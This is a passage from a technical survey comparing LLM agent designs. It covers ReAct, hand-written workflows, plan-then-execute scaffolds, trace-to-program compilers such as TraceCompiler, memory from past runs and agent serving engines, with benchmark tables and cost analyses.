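All four models had the same tools and tasks, so these results don't show what happens when a developer changes the tools or the prompt. A new tool can allow a transition that the developer had marked as invalid, and the chain would still give it a probability of zero. A new instruction to keep metal out of the microwave could make the chain overestimate the risk, so that ProbGuard interrupts an agent that has become safer.

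ProbGuard's warnings also change the agent's behavior. In reflect mode, the warning becomes part of the history from which the model chooses its next action. If the traces come from runs without warnings, the chain has no data on how the agent behaves after receiving one.

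## Hand-written workflows against ReAct with the same tools

For the meeting task, a developer could write a short workflow that handles most of what an agent would encounter. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested such workflows on 19 tasks, including one about scheduling appointments.

Each workflow was a Python function that called tools in an order a person wrote. Some tools were ordinary code, and others were "pseudo-tools", which sent one piece of the problem to a language model without the rest of the history. The ReAct agent had the same tools but chose the order itself. Both used DeepSeek-V3.1.

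The researchers spent about six weeks on the workflows. Each researcher took one to three benchmarks and tried different tools, prompts and loops on development data. The scores below come from separate test data, and costs are in dollars per 100 problems.

| Task | Workflow, accuracy | ReAct, accuracy | Workflow, cost | ReAct, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on financial reports (FinQA) | 75% | 32% | 0.12 | 0.95 |
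| Income tax | 50% | 15% | 1.01 | 3.49 |
| Tracking moved objects | 58% | 36% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Medical records | 87% | 69% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Scheduling appointments | 62% | 46% | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Planning meetings | 37% | 23% | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Assigning teams | 61% | 49% | 0.28 | 1.38 |
| Airline baggage fees | 98% | 89% | 0.97 | 2.40 |
| Murder mysteries | 68% | 62% | 0.47 | 1.34 |
| Planning trips | 21% | 16% | 0.37 | 1.19 |
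| Medical scores from rules | 50% | 47% | 0.27 | 1.29 |
| Basketball contract rules | 61% | 59% | 1.49 | 2.95 |
| Plausible sports sentences | 87% | 88% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Medical scores from formulas | 81% | 82% | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| Retail customer service (τ-bench) | 52% | 56% | 4.75 | 7.03 |
| Naming shapes | 30% | 35% | 0.63 | 2.40 |
| Word problems with tables | 90% | 97% | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Working out dates | 84% | 93% | 0.28 | 0.99 |
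| Questions on a table of penguins | 63% | 72% | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Average | 64% | 56% | 0.70 | 1.66 |

The workflows were more accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks and cheaper on all of them. On average, ReAct cost 2.4 times as much. The usual reason, according to *As Expected?* (2026), is that a reactive agent runs the model once per action, and the model has to process the context and reason again each time.

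FinQA and income tax account for just over half of the accuracy gap. Without them, the workflows' average lead falls from 8 percentage points to 4. On FinQA, the same model with no tools scored 62%, almost twice ReAct's score, so the agent probably had trouble using the tools. Kumar and colleagues report that the agent's tool calls often failed because of errors in syntax or meaning. In a later experiment, the scaffold couldn't parse the format DeepSeek's models used for tool calls, and every affected ReAct configuration scored zero. That can't have happened throughout the main comparison, but a milder form of the problem may have lowered some scores.

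### Where ReAct did better

Six of ReAct's seven wins were on short problems that contain all the information needed to solve them. That alone can't explain the wins, because the workflows did better on the murder mysteries and trip plans, which are also self-contained. On the shape and penguin tasks, the model scored 53% and 93% with no tools, well above both the workflow and ReAct. Splitting these problems into steps seems to have lowered scores, and ReAct may have lost less because it didn't have to follow every step.

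The seventh win is in retail customer service, the kind of task people build agents for, because they can't predict what the customer will say next. The difference was only 30 successes against 28 in 54 conversations. The workflow also wasn't completely fixed, since a model call chose between several versions of it. Of the seven wins, only those on dates and word problems are about twice their standard error, and the rest could easily be due to chance.

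### Fixed order or better instructions?

The people who wrote the workflows had weeks to learn what each task needed, while the ReAct agent got a default prompt generated from a description of the task. The comparison therefore combines the effect of fixing the order of steps with the effect of knowing a good order.

Other results from the same experiments suggest that the knowledge matters more. Tuning the prompts of a model without tools raised its average accuracy from 47% to 56%, the same as ReAct's. Without instructions that described a procedure, the model reached only 50%. The researchers didn't tune the ReAct agent's prompt in this way, and a similar gain would have closed its gap with the hand-written workflows.

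The researchers also had the model write a complete program for each problem, using the same tools, before it saw any results. These programs fixed the order of steps in advance without weeks of human learning. They averaged 49%, below ReAct, and scored 15% on retail customer service, where ReAct scored 56%.

The choice of tools matters too. On eight of the tasks, Kumar and colleagues gave ReAct a set of pseudo-tools that a model had derived from recorded runs. ReAct averaged 54% with these tools and 44% with the hand-made ones, while the hand-written workflows averaged 55%. But ReAct with the derived tools cost an average of $11.17 per 100 problems, compared with $0.49 for the workflows. Most of the $11.17 came from the basketball task.

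In *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a model needs a program to enforce the order of steps or only needs the instructions. They wrote flowcharts for travel booking, Zoom support and insurance claims, the last with 55 nodes. In one version, a LangGraph program controlled the conversation and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt for the current node. In the other, Claude had the whole flowchart in its prompt and managed the conversation itself.

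| Flowchart | Failed, program in control | Failed, flowchart in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 24.0% | 11.5% |
| Zoom support | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| Insurance claims | 17.0% | 5.0% |

Putting the flowchart in the prompt cost 30–40% more per conversation, because the model had to read it at every turn. The failure rates come from Claude's own ratings of simulated conversations, but GPT-4.1 also rated task success significantly higher with the flowchart in the prompt. The LangGraph program made an extra model call to choose each branch, and those choices caused many of its failures. A workflow whose branches are ordinary code would avoid such errors, so this result doesn't contradict the savings Kumar and colleagues found. The result shows that a capable model can follow a written procedure without a program enforcing it.

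Kumar and colleagues also tested only one model in the main comparison, and their tasks are unusually regular. Each benchmark repeats one kind of problem, so a developer who studies 100 examples knows roughly what the next 100 will look like. For meeting planning, an automated search found a program that solved every test problem without calling a model, while the hand-written workflow solved 37%. The study did not include SWE-bench, where each issue needs different changes.

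Even on regular work, running costs alone may not justify writing a workflow. The average saving was about one cent per problem. If a workflow takes $2,000 of someone's time to write, it needs about 210,000 runs to recover that cost, or fewer if its higher accuracy is also worth money.

### Choosing ReAct for a fixed process

Some developers choose ReAct even when they already have a graph of the process. In *Beyond Generalist LLMs*, a July 2026 study from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues converted ten business-process diagrams into ReAct agents. The diagrams had between 9 and 52 nodes, and the inputs fully determined the correct path through each one. They acknowledge that a fixed graph could have run these processes, but give three reasons for using ReAct: an agent can adapt when a user corrects an earlier answer, it can handle realistic processes that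 don't follow a fixed path, and staff who don't program can edit its instructions.

The tests didn't cover any of these advantages, since every process was deterministic. The tests compared the bank's specialized agent generator with two general coding assistants, Cline and Roo, that built agents from the same diagrams. The generator's agents made exactly the prescribed tool calls in 57.69% of runs, compared with 48.62% for Cline's and 38.11% for Roo's.

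The evaluation had no fixed-graph baseline, but a correct program following the diagram would make the prescribed calls every time, as long as the tools worked. The best ReAct agents departed from the diagram in about 42% of runs, and most of their errors were missed calls. Some of those runs may still have reached the right result, but in a bank, skipping a required check can be a failure even then.

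### Planning first, then executing

A middle option is to have the model write a new plan for each request and then carry it out with few further model calls. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. A planner writes every step before any tool runs, using placeholders such as #E1 for results that don't exist yet. A worker runs the tools and fills in the placeholders. A solver then reads the plan and the results and writes the answer.

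This saves tokens because the scaffold no longer resends the whole history at every step. Suppose the instructions, examples and question take F tokens, each step adds s tokens, and there are k steps. The approximate input is

ReAct: kF + s × k(k − 1)/2

ReWOO: 2F + ks

With F = 1,000, s = 200 and k = 5, ReAct uses 7,000 tokens and ReWOO uses 3,000. With 20 steps, ReAct uses 58,000 and ReWOO uses 6,000.

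On six benchmarks with GPT-3.5, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct. Xu and colleagues report an absolute accuracy gain of 4.4%, but their results show an average gain of 2.6 percentage points, which is a relative gain of about 4.4%. When every tool returned "No evidence found", ReWOO's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 42.4% to 13.2%, while ReAct's fell from 40.8% to zero. ReAct often kept switching between failing tools until it reached the token limit.

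Kim, Moon and colleagues introduced LLMCompiler in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023). It turns the plan into a dependency graph and runs independent steps at the same time. On HotpotQA questions that compare two things, it was 1.8 times as fast as ReAct and cost less than a third as much, with nearly the same accuracy. Current models can issue several calls at once without such a planner, so ReAct has since gained part of this advantage.

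The same paper includes the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. In each round, LLMCompiler proposes partial solutions and keeps the most promising to build on in the next. A single plan can't cover every round because later rounds depend on which partial solutions were kept, so LLMCompiler writes a new plan after each one.

### One repair: Profile-Then-Reason

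Enabe (2026), in *Profile-Then-Reason*, allows a plan to change, but only once. The first model call writes the workflow, along with its assumptions and rules for expected problems. Ordinary code then runs the steps. It can fill in arguments from earlier results, adjust them if a condition holds, and retry a failed call. After the last step, the program calculates a trust score:

trust = max(0, 1 − total penalties)

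The penalties cover failed steps, empty or very short results, and similar warning signs. If the score is below a threshold, or if a failure has broken the workflow, a model call rewrites the plan and the program runs the new one. A final call writes the answer. That makes two model calls normally and three with a repair, however many tools the plan uses. (The limit doesn't count a retry if the first plan is malformed.)

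For the meeting agent, the check could come too late. Suppose the plan finds the event, gets Friday's slots, moves the meeting to the first slot, 10:00, and sends Ana that time. If someone else takes the slot before the update and no retry rule covers this, the update fails, but the program can still send the message. Ana would get the wrong time, as in run C, before the trust score triggered a repair. Enabe tested the method only with Wikipedia searches and lookups, which do no harm if they are unnecessary.

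The experiment used six benchmarks and four models, with 50 questions for each combination.

| Benchmark | Models for which Profile-Then-Reason did better | Average difference from ReAct, points |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open (questions typed into Google) | 4 of 4 | +29.2 |
| TriviaQA | 4 of 4 | +26.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3 of 4 | +12.9 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions with hidden steps) | 3 of 4 | +7.0 |
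| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 1 of 4 | −12.0 |
| HotpotQA | 1 of 4 | −13.2 |

Profile-Then-Reason did better than ReAct in 16 of the 24 combinations and cost 12% less in total. Enabe warns that differences below about ten points may be noise. If only larger differences are counted, Profile-Then-Reason did better in 11 combinations and ReAct did better in five.

The ReAct baseline looks suspiciously weak. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it got none of the 50 NQ-Open questions right, although these are ordinary factual questions. Responses had to match an accepted answer almost word for word, so the agent may have known the answers but written them as full sentences. If so, the largest gains in the table come partly from how the answers were formatted.

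Enabe attributes the HotpotQA result to questions whose second search depends on what the first one finds, such as which university the director of *Inception* attended. Yet ReWOO, which plans its steps in advance, slightly outscored ReAct on HotpotQA. One likely reason is that ReWOO's plans could include a model call to find the director's name in the first page, while Profile-Then-Reason relied on fixed rules to extract it.

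Planning ahead is much harder when earlier results determine which steps are needed or how many. Xu and colleagues give the example of a household agent told to put a vase in a safe. The room has more than 20 drawers, shelves and cabinets, any of which could hold a vase, so the planner has to include a search of them all. ReAct can stop at the first vase. Plans also fail when a step doesn't return what later steps need. In one ReWOO failure, the plan was to look up a person on Wikipedia and then extract their age, but the page didn't give it. A single repair to the plan can fix one unexpected result, but not a series of them.

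Tests on newer models have no consistent winner. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared ReAct with two scaffolds that plan first, on five models. On the harder questions, both planning scaffolds clearly beat ReAct for Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 once Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were only six points apart. ReAct also had a different web tool, which could explain some of the differences. On τ³-bench, *Prefix Executability* (2026) reports that ReAct with a plan had the highest final success rate for GPT-5.4, at 51%, but that plain ReAct was the most reliable in the intermediate steps.

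### Replacing an agent and describing one

*SemaClaw* (2026) also raises the objection that a fixed graph covers only what its designer anticipated. That objection still stands, but the results from Kumar and colleagues show how much a designer can anticipate when the work is regular. On most of their tasks, a fixed workflow was more accurate than the ReAct agent and cost less. Workflows can also be more predictable. *FlowScout* (2026), which generates workflows automatically, repeated each query ten times and found that its workflows' scores varied less than ReAct's.

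A workflow can replace an agent without doing what the agent would have done. On FinQA, the workflow answered 75% of questions correctly and ReAct answered 32%, so the workflow was right and the agent was wrong on at least 43% of the questions. The workflow's runs therefore can't show where the agent would fail, what it would cost or which tools it would call.

The bank's agents give a more direct measure of how well a graph describes an agent. Their instructions contained the process from the diagram, and the inputs determined a single correct path, yet even the best group followed that path exactly in only 58% of runs. A company can use the diagram to predict every step if it runs the diagram as a program, but it still needs traces to know what a ReAct agent did.

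## TraceCompiler: turning recorded runs into a program

The workflows that Kumar and colleagues tested took about six weeks to write by hand. A company that already runs an agent can also get procedures from its logs, which contain many traces of the same kinds of request. Compiling turns these traces into a program that repeats the task with few or no model decisions.

*TraceCompiler*, which El Yadouni and Li released in August 2026, uses a language model to turn a group of recorded runs into a program. The model follows ten-step instructions and analyzes the runs once. Later requests that closely match those runs go to the program, and all others go to the ordinary agent.

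The traces may be incomplete. The published AppWorld runs, for example, record the arguments of each call but not what the call returned. The compiler then has to infer where a value came from without the output that contained it.

### Separating the procedure from the noise

TraceCompiler first groups traces by intent, the kind of task the user wants done. It converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, counting the user's request twice, and groups conversations that are similar enough. It sets aside groups with fewer than five traces. El Yadouni and Li prefer too many groups to too few, because splitting one intent across two groups still produces two working programs, while putting two intents in one group causes the compiler to mix their procedures.

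Grouping is the least certain part of the system. On 720 travel dialogues, it produced 50 groups, and 93% of the dialogues it placed matched their group's main topic. But it placed only half of the dialogues, and the authors couldn't reproduce the result from the data they released. The closest rerun gave 12 groups and a 55% match.

The compiler then removes steps that the program won't need, such as reading a tool's documentation. The hardest part is deciding what to do with repeated calls. The compiler compares their arguments, because one failed search retried six times and searches for seven different songs both produce seven calls.

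| Repeated calls | Interpretation | In the program |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments change until a call succeeds | Retry | The last call only |
| Each call is for a different item | Genuine repetition | One call per item, in parallel |
| The query stays the same and the page number rises | Reading a long list | A loop |
| The arguments are identical and nothing uses the result | Dead read | Nothing |

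In Run B of the meeting task, the two get_free_slots calls have identical arguments, so a strict version of the rule would drop one as a duplicate, even though the agent needed the second call to find 11:30. El Yadouni and Li acknowledge that their strictest count treats such rereads as noise.

A step can also matter even if no later call uses a value from it. If an agent reads the refund policy and then issues a refund, the refund call may contain nothing from the policy. The compiler can label a step as required by a policy, but a log without results or reasoning may contain little evidence that the label applies.

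### Deciding what must come first

TraceCompiler doesn't assume that one call depends on another because it came later. Suppose call b has an argument with the value v. The compiler makes b depend on an earlier call a only if two conditions hold:

1. It can trace v to the output of a.
2. It has ruled out every other origin of v, including the user's request, fixed background information, default settings and the output of every other earlier call.

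For each dependency, TraceCompiler records the value, the argument, the presumed source and the alternatives it ruled out, so a person can check the reasoning. If another source is plausible, it marks the dependency as "suspected", and the program doesn't have to follow the order that dependency implies.

In run A, the user asked for the first free slot without naming a time, so the 10:00 in update_event can only have come from get_free_slots. The program must therefore call get_free_slots before update_event. In run B, if find_contact and find_event both returned Ana's address, either could have supplied the address in send_message, so both dependencies would be only suspected.

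However, the data rule doesn't require the program to move the meeting before messaging Ana. The message contains the time, which came from get_free_slots, and nothing that only update_event could have supplied. A program could therefore message Ana first, and if the update then failed, it would repeat run C's mistake. TraceCompiler's programs can include conditions on steps, but the compiler would have to infer this one from something other than the flow of values. *AgentPRO* (Ren and Wang, 2026), a later framework for making agents cheaper to run, treats the required order of outside actions as a separate kind of constraint, though its prototype doesn't yet extract all such constraints automatically.

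Finally, the compiler sorts every argument by where its value comes from.

| Class | Source of the value | Possible example for the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same in every trace of the intent | The user's calendar ID |
| User input | The request | Ana's name |
| Copy | The output of an earlier call | The ID of the Thursday meeting |
| Transform | A fixed calculation on known values | The end time, from the start time and length |
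| Model decision | A judgment about meaning | Which of two Anas the user means |

Only the last class needs a model when the program runs. A login token counts as a copy even if it stays the same throughout a run, because it can expire before the next run.

### How well the rule finds dependencies

El Yadouni and Li tested the dependency rule on T1, a set of computer-generated travel dialogues with plans written as code. The code shows exactly which step uses which result. In the training portion, 3,350 dialogues contain at least one dependency, and together they contain 15,775 dependencies. The researchers replaced each variable name with a meaningless label, using the same label wherever the variable appeared.

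Running the full compiler on every dialogue would have been expensive, so the paper uses a simpler program without a language model. To find where each label in a call's arguments came from, the program picks the most recent earlier call that doesn't have the label in its own arguments, since a call that uses a value didn't produce it. In the table, precision is the share of proposed dependencies that were real, and recall is the share of real ones that the method found.

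| Which calls the method links | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of consecutive calls | 0.584 | 0.908 | 0.711 |
| Every earlier call with every later call | 0.231 | 0.998 | 0.376 |
| Consecutive calls that recur in at least 60% of a group's traces | 0.617 | 0.842 | 0.712 |
| Call using a label and the most recent candidate | 0.928 | 0.943 | 0.936 |
| Call using a label and a random candidate | 0.403 | 0.440 | 0.420 |
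| Call using a label and the earliest candidate | 0.146 | 0.073 | 0.097 |

The third method resembles a directly-follows graph with its rare arrows hidden. About 38% of its proposed dependencies were false, so even when two steps often occur in the same order, that is weak evidence that one depends on the other.

The last three rows differ only in which candidate the program picks, and they show that choosing the most recent one accounts for most of the program's success. Ruling out other sources did little to identify the right one, since an average of 8.2 candidates remained for each label. Recency probably works well here because so many dependencies are between neighbouring calls. Linking every consecutive pair of calls finds 91% of them. The most recent candidate may be a worse guess in a trace where the agent switches between unrelated tasks.

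The labels also made the test easier. When a call's arguments contained a label, the call used that variable 99.8% of the time, according to the plan, so the program only had to find which earlier call had produced it. In an ordinary log, an argument can match an earlier call's output by coincidence or because the user mentioned the same date. The order-based methods didn't have the labels, so the labels account for part of the gap.

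The full compiler, which can consider what a value means, found 248 of the 250 dependencies in 48 dialogues and proposed two incorrect ones. This result comes from a single run, and the researchers didn't record the model's version or publish the individual predictions. They also report a precision of 0.993 for login tokens on AppWorld, but they call this a self-consistency check because their method for restoring the missing tokens relied on nearly the same assumption as the rule they were testing.

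### Requesting money on Venmo

In the first of two case studies, TraceCompiler compiles three AppWorld runs in which an agent requests money from someone through the payment app Venmo. In each run, the agent logs in, finds the recipient and creates the request. Together the runs contain 34 calls, about half of them documentation lookups. In one run the agent also retries a login with a corrected password, and in another it reads three pages of the user's friends list.

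The compiled program needs three calls for each of two runs and five for the third, which has to read the three pages. The total of 11 calls assumes that the program already has a valid login token, and a fresh session would need more.

The compiler found that the payment request depends on the token from the Venmo login. It also traced the phone app password to a list of passwords the agent had read nine calls earlier. A method limited to consecutive calls would have linked that password to an unrelated documentation lookup.

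To find the recipient, runs 1 and 3 searched the user's Venmo friends, while run 2 searched the phone's contacts. Nothing in the traces showed why they differed, so the compiler left the choice to the model. El Yadouni and Li consider a fixed rule unsafe here, because searching two address books for a first name alone could send the request to the wrong person.

To test the program on unseen cases, TraceCompiler held out each of the three runs in turn and allowed only the kinds of search used in the other two. AppWorld checks each of these tasks with seven tests of the final database.

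| Held-out run | Searches allowed | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Venmo friends and phone contacts | 7 of 7 |
| 2 | Venmo friends only | 1 of 7 |
| 3 | Venmo friends and phone contacts | 7 of 7 |

The recipient in run 2 wasn't among the user's Venmo friends. Neither of the other runs included a search of the phone's contacts, so the program wasn't allowed to search them. It escalated, meaning it stopped without requesting any money. A less strict program might have picked the first friend in the list.

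A task counts as completed only if all its tests pass, so the success rate is two tasks out of three, not the 71% of tests (15 of 21) that passed. For run 2, the program passed one of the seven tests even though it requested no money.

The held-out test is also weaker than it sounds, because the researchers restricted a program compiled from all three runs instead of compiling a new one from two. Under the compiler's own instructions, two runs are too few to compile a program.

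### The path taken and the paths not tried

An earlier version of the paper claimed that the program needed both kinds of search. When the researchers ran the program with only the phone search, it passed every test for all three runs, so they withdrew the claim.

Their first correction, that the Venmo search worked only for run 1, was also wrong. The test program had dropped the search term and the page number, so it read only the first page of an unfiltered list. With both restored, the search worked for runs 1 and 3.

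A trace shows which path an agent took, but not whether other paths would have worked. An agent might search Venmo friends because that is the only way to find the person, or because that function came first in the documentation, and the trace can look the same in both cases. Repeated runs of the same request can help if some happen to try the other path. These three runs each handled a different request, and each request was run only once, so the only way to find out whether the other search would have worked was to try it.

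The same limit applies to the steps that the compiler removes. If an agent reads a page and never uses its contents, the run probably would have succeeded without that step, but the trace doesn't prove it. El Yadouni and Li conclude that when a branch controls an irreversible action, the compiler should have to execute each path to test whether it is sufficient. Such tests are easy in a simulator, but a company can't send real payment requests to its customers to find out which branch it needs.

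### Adding songs or removing them

In the second case, TraceCompiler compiled three runs in which an agent used the songs on a Todoist to-do list to change a Spotify playlist. The runs contain 106 calls, 36 of them documentation lookups. The agent searched for up to seven songs in each run, using a different query each time, so the compiler kept those searches and let them run in parallel. It dropped two identical requests for a list of Todoist projects, which the agent never used. Either 59 or 45 calls remain, depending on how strictly the count treats identical calls.

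The compiler then had to determine whether the agent had added the songs to the playlist or removed them. The log used one name for the functions that show a playlist, add a song and remove a song, and it had lost the song and playlist identifiers. In all three runs the agent had read the documentation for both adding and removing songs, so the compiler could not determine which it had done and produced no program.

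The compiler could have left the choice to a model at run time, as it did with the Venmo recipient, but its instructions forbid this when the possible actions are opposites and irreversible. The stated reason is that a model at run time would have less evidence than the compiler. That seems doubtful here, because the exported traces didn't include the users' requests. A model at run time would see the new request, which would presumably say whether to add or remove the songs.

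Refusing was still the right decision with such a poor log. But the ambiguity came from the log, not the task, and recording the original function names would probably have resolved it. El Yadouni and Li therefore recommend merging tool names cautiously. They contrast their approach with *Lifting Traces to Logic* (2026), which also turns traces into programs but, by their account, invents a branch or condition to resolve ambiguity.

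### Cost, coverage and changing tools

AppWorld has published runs for 56 such scenarios, but the researchers compiled only two. They don't know how often the compiler would produce a program rather than refuse, and they say a company deciding whether to use the compiler would need that figure most.

The paper reports how many calls looked removable in all 56 scenarios, counting only documentation lookups and exact repeats. The median share per scenario was 51.4%, with a range from 12.1% to 99.3%. These percentages don't measure savings, because nobody compiled or ran the programs, and the count includes rereads that may have been necessary.

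El Yadouni and Li have no software that executes the compiler's output, so they translated even the Venmo program into calls by hand. They also wrote rules to extract details such as the recipient's name from these particular requests. The 15 passed tests therefore depended on both the compiled steps and the researchers' own code.

They didn't measure how many tokens compiling uses either. If compiling uses C tokens and the program saves s tokens per run, compiling saves tokens overall only after C/s runs. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026), which describes a similar approach in a production system, puts an agent's run at 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, a fixed workflow with a few model calls at 1,000 to 5,000, and a fully fixed program at zero. If the program saved 20,000 tokens per run, it would take 100 runs to make up for a compiler that used 2 million tokens.

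The program also has to keep working for that long. An ordinary agent rereads the documentation and may adapt when a tool changes. A compiled program runs without rereading it, so a change could make the program do the wrong thing without any error. TraceCompiler cannot detect such changes. The researchers also did not test how reliably it matches new requests to programs, although a wrong match could start a payment.

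### Testing a program before keeping it

*PreAct* (Li, 2026) takes a more practical approach to uncertainty about what a trace proves. It works with agents that operate a phone, computer or website through the screen, and compiles one successful run into a program. Before each action, the program checks that the screen looks as expected, and if it doesn't, the agent takes over. When the program works, it is 8.5 to 13 times as fast as the agent and makes no model calls between steps.

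Before storing a new program, PreAct resets the environment, runs the program from the start and has an independent evaluator check the result. This catches programs that reach their last step without doing the task, such as one that saves a contact form with the name missing. Performance improved over repeated runs on all three benchmarks with this check, but got worse without it as faulty programs accumulated. The difference was 1.75 to 2.6 tasks per benchmark.

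The check shows that the stored path works, so PreAct doesn't have to establish whether other paths would also work. But the check requires an environment that can be reset and an evaluator that can identify the right result. Benchmarks provide both, but a company's live systems often provide neither.

*SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compiles parts of tasks instead of whole ones. Its system looks for procedures that recur in many successful runs, such as searching a room until an object turns up, and makes each one a function that the agent can call. Using GPT-4o, the agent completed 99.3% of ALFWorld's household tasks with these functions and 96.3% without them.

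When the researchers gave the agent the same procedures as written descriptions, it completed 97.0% of the 134 tasks, only three fewer tasks than with code. Comparing many runs mattered far more. When the system made functions from each run separately, it produced 43 overlapping functions instead of five, and success fell to 53.0%. This supports compiling from groups of traces, as TraceCompiler does.

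### Past runs as written guidance

If written descriptions do nearly as well as code, a developer may not need a compiler. The best-known method that uses written descriptions is Agent Workflow Memory. According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), it extracts common sequences of actions from past runs and gives them to the model as a high-level guide. The model still chooses every step, so it can ignore advice that doesn't fit, but the developer still pays for a model call at each step.

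Results for Agent Workflow Memory vary widely. In Guo and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, an agent using it completed 54.5% of the ALFWorld tasks, while a plain ReAct agent completed 82.0%. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, tested it with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that the average across eight sets of tasks rose slightly, from 79.5 to 81.6. Both teams used their own adaptations of the method, so the model may not explain the whole difference.

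Lee and colleagues also looked at tasks the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with it. A judge model traced 52% of these failures to stored advice the agent had followed. The most common problem was that the advice was wrong. As with TraceCompiler's branches, a successful run doesn't show which of its actions caused the success, so a system that extracts lessons from it has to guess.

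The paper's own system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to its original trace and tells the agent to check the trace when the lesson is unclear or conflicts with another. Adding the traces to the same lessons raised the average score from 87.0 to 90.2. With WikiTrace, the agent failed 4.5% of the tasks that it usually solved without memory. When rerun without memory, it failed 9.7% of them, so some failures that seem to be caused by bad advice are ordinary variation between runs.

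Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that a wrong rule can also persist, because it influences later runs and a system that learns from those runs may write the same rule again. They compared storing raw traces with storing rules and summaries on three benchmarks with three models. Raw traces did better in seven of the nine combinations and trailed by about one point or less in the other two.

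Which advice the agent sees also matters. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026), Fang, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM gave a GPT-4.1 agent tips from past AppWorld runs. In the setting with the most consistent results, the agent completed 73.2% of tasks, up from 69.6% without tips, and all variants of 64.3% of scenarios, up from 50.0%. These gains are about six of 168 tasks and eight of 56 scenarios. With tips from only the three most similar past tasks, the agent completed 66.7% of tasks, fewer than it did without tips.

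Guidance can be as little as a suggested next tool. In *Experience-Evolving Multi-Turn Tool-Use Agent with Hybrid Episodic-Procedural Memory*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) build a graph of which tool followed which in successful runs and offer the model two candidates for its next call. The graph records only the order of calls, so it would be poor evidence for a compiled program. It is safer as a source of suggestions because the model can choose a different tool.

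### Reusing plans and choices

*Agentic Plan Caching*, by Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025), stores plans mainly to save money. After a successful run, it removes names and numbers from the plan and files the result under a keyword such as "mean calculation". When a new request has the same keyword, a small model adapts the stored plan. Otherwise, a large model writes a new plan.

With GPT-4o as the large model, this cut costs by an average of 50.31% and kept 96.61% of the accuracy. The reported 27.28% reduction in running time comes from 100 questions in one benchmark, FinanceBench. Stored plans covered 46% of those questions. When the researchers accepted roughly similar keywords, coverage rose to 64%, but accuracy fell from 85.5% to 77.0%. TraceCompiler's matching step has the same trade-off, and a wrong match matters more if the stored procedure moves money.

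AgentPRO can reuse even less, only the names of functions that were useful in earlier runs. It reads the functions' current documentation and writes new code each time, so a changed tool is less likely to cause a silent error. In ten attempts at one Spotify task, this reduced median token use from 17,336 to 12,920, and every attempt succeeded. Collecting the information from earlier runs had taken 24,815 tokens, which the savings would offset after about six runs of that task.

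Ren and Wang also report a larger saving on AppWorld, with 41.85% fewer tokens and 110 of 115 tasks completed. But that comparison used no information from past runs, so the saving came from other changes, such as shortening the prompts and avoiding repeated reads. They also chose the 115 tasks because the original agent had completed them once, and that agent might well have failed a few on a second run too.

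## AgentWeave and Autellix: scheduling agents whose next step is unknown

Requests that match no compiled program still go to an ordinary agent. A company that hosts its own models may have many agents sharing a few graphics processors (GPUs), and software called a serving engine sets the order in which their model calls run. The engine could schedule the calls better with a list of each agent's remaining steps.

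### What a server could do with the graph

The graph would help the engine order requests. If one agent needs a single call to finish and another needs 50, serving the shorter one first lowers the average waiting time, but only a graph of the remaining steps would show which agent has fewer calls left.

Knowing an agent's next step would also help the engine manage memory. As a model reads text, it computes intermediate values for every token, and the engine can keep these in GPU memory as a key-value cache. A ReAct agent sends its whole history at every step, so with the cache the engine has to process only the new part. But while the agent waits for a tool, its cache takes up memory that other agents could use. The engine has to keep the cache, move it to slower memory or delete it, with no information about when the agent will return.

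Finally, a graph shows which steps can overlap. If find_contact and find_event don't need each other's results, the meeting agent could run both at once.

Yuan and colleagues' measurements show how hard an agent's tool time and token use are to predict. In their runs of Claude Code, tools took between 2% and 29% of the running time, depending on the benchmark and model. A file edit took less than a tenth of a second, but fetching a web page took 30 seconds on average in one configuration, and handing work to a subagent took more than 15 minutes in another. Failed runs also tend to use more tokens. GPT-5.5's failed runs used 27.5% more than its successful ones on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 20.2% more on SWE-bench Pro, and the engine can't predict which runs will fail.

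The cache matters most when too many agents run at once. Yuan and colleagues added agents to one Qwen3.6-27B server until the agents' caches no longer fit in memory.

| Benchmark | Agents at once | Input found in the cache | Tokens per second, per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 15 | 98.9% | 30.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 20 | 16.8% | 17.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 25 | 19.2% | 10.3 |
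| DABStep (data analysis) | 5 | 98.5% | 34.1 |
| DABStep (data analysis) | 10 | 25.2% | 22.2 |
| DABStep (data analysis) | 15 | 26.6% | 14.8 |

On Terminal-Bench, going from 15 agents to 25 cut the speed of each request by 66%, so the server probably produced less text in total. On DABStep, total output probably rose at ten agents and then stopped growing.

### Autellix: priority from past service

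*Autellix* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a serving engine that assumes no knowledge of an agent's future calls. The conference version calls the engine *Agentix* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), but later papers still use the old name.

Autellix treats each agent as a program. It opens an entry in a table when the agent starts and updates it as model calls arrive and finish, so its picture of the agent's graph grows during the run. Autellix uses this table to set priorities. For an agent that makes one call at a time, the priority value of call j is

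p(j) = t₁ + t₂ + … + tⱼ₋₁

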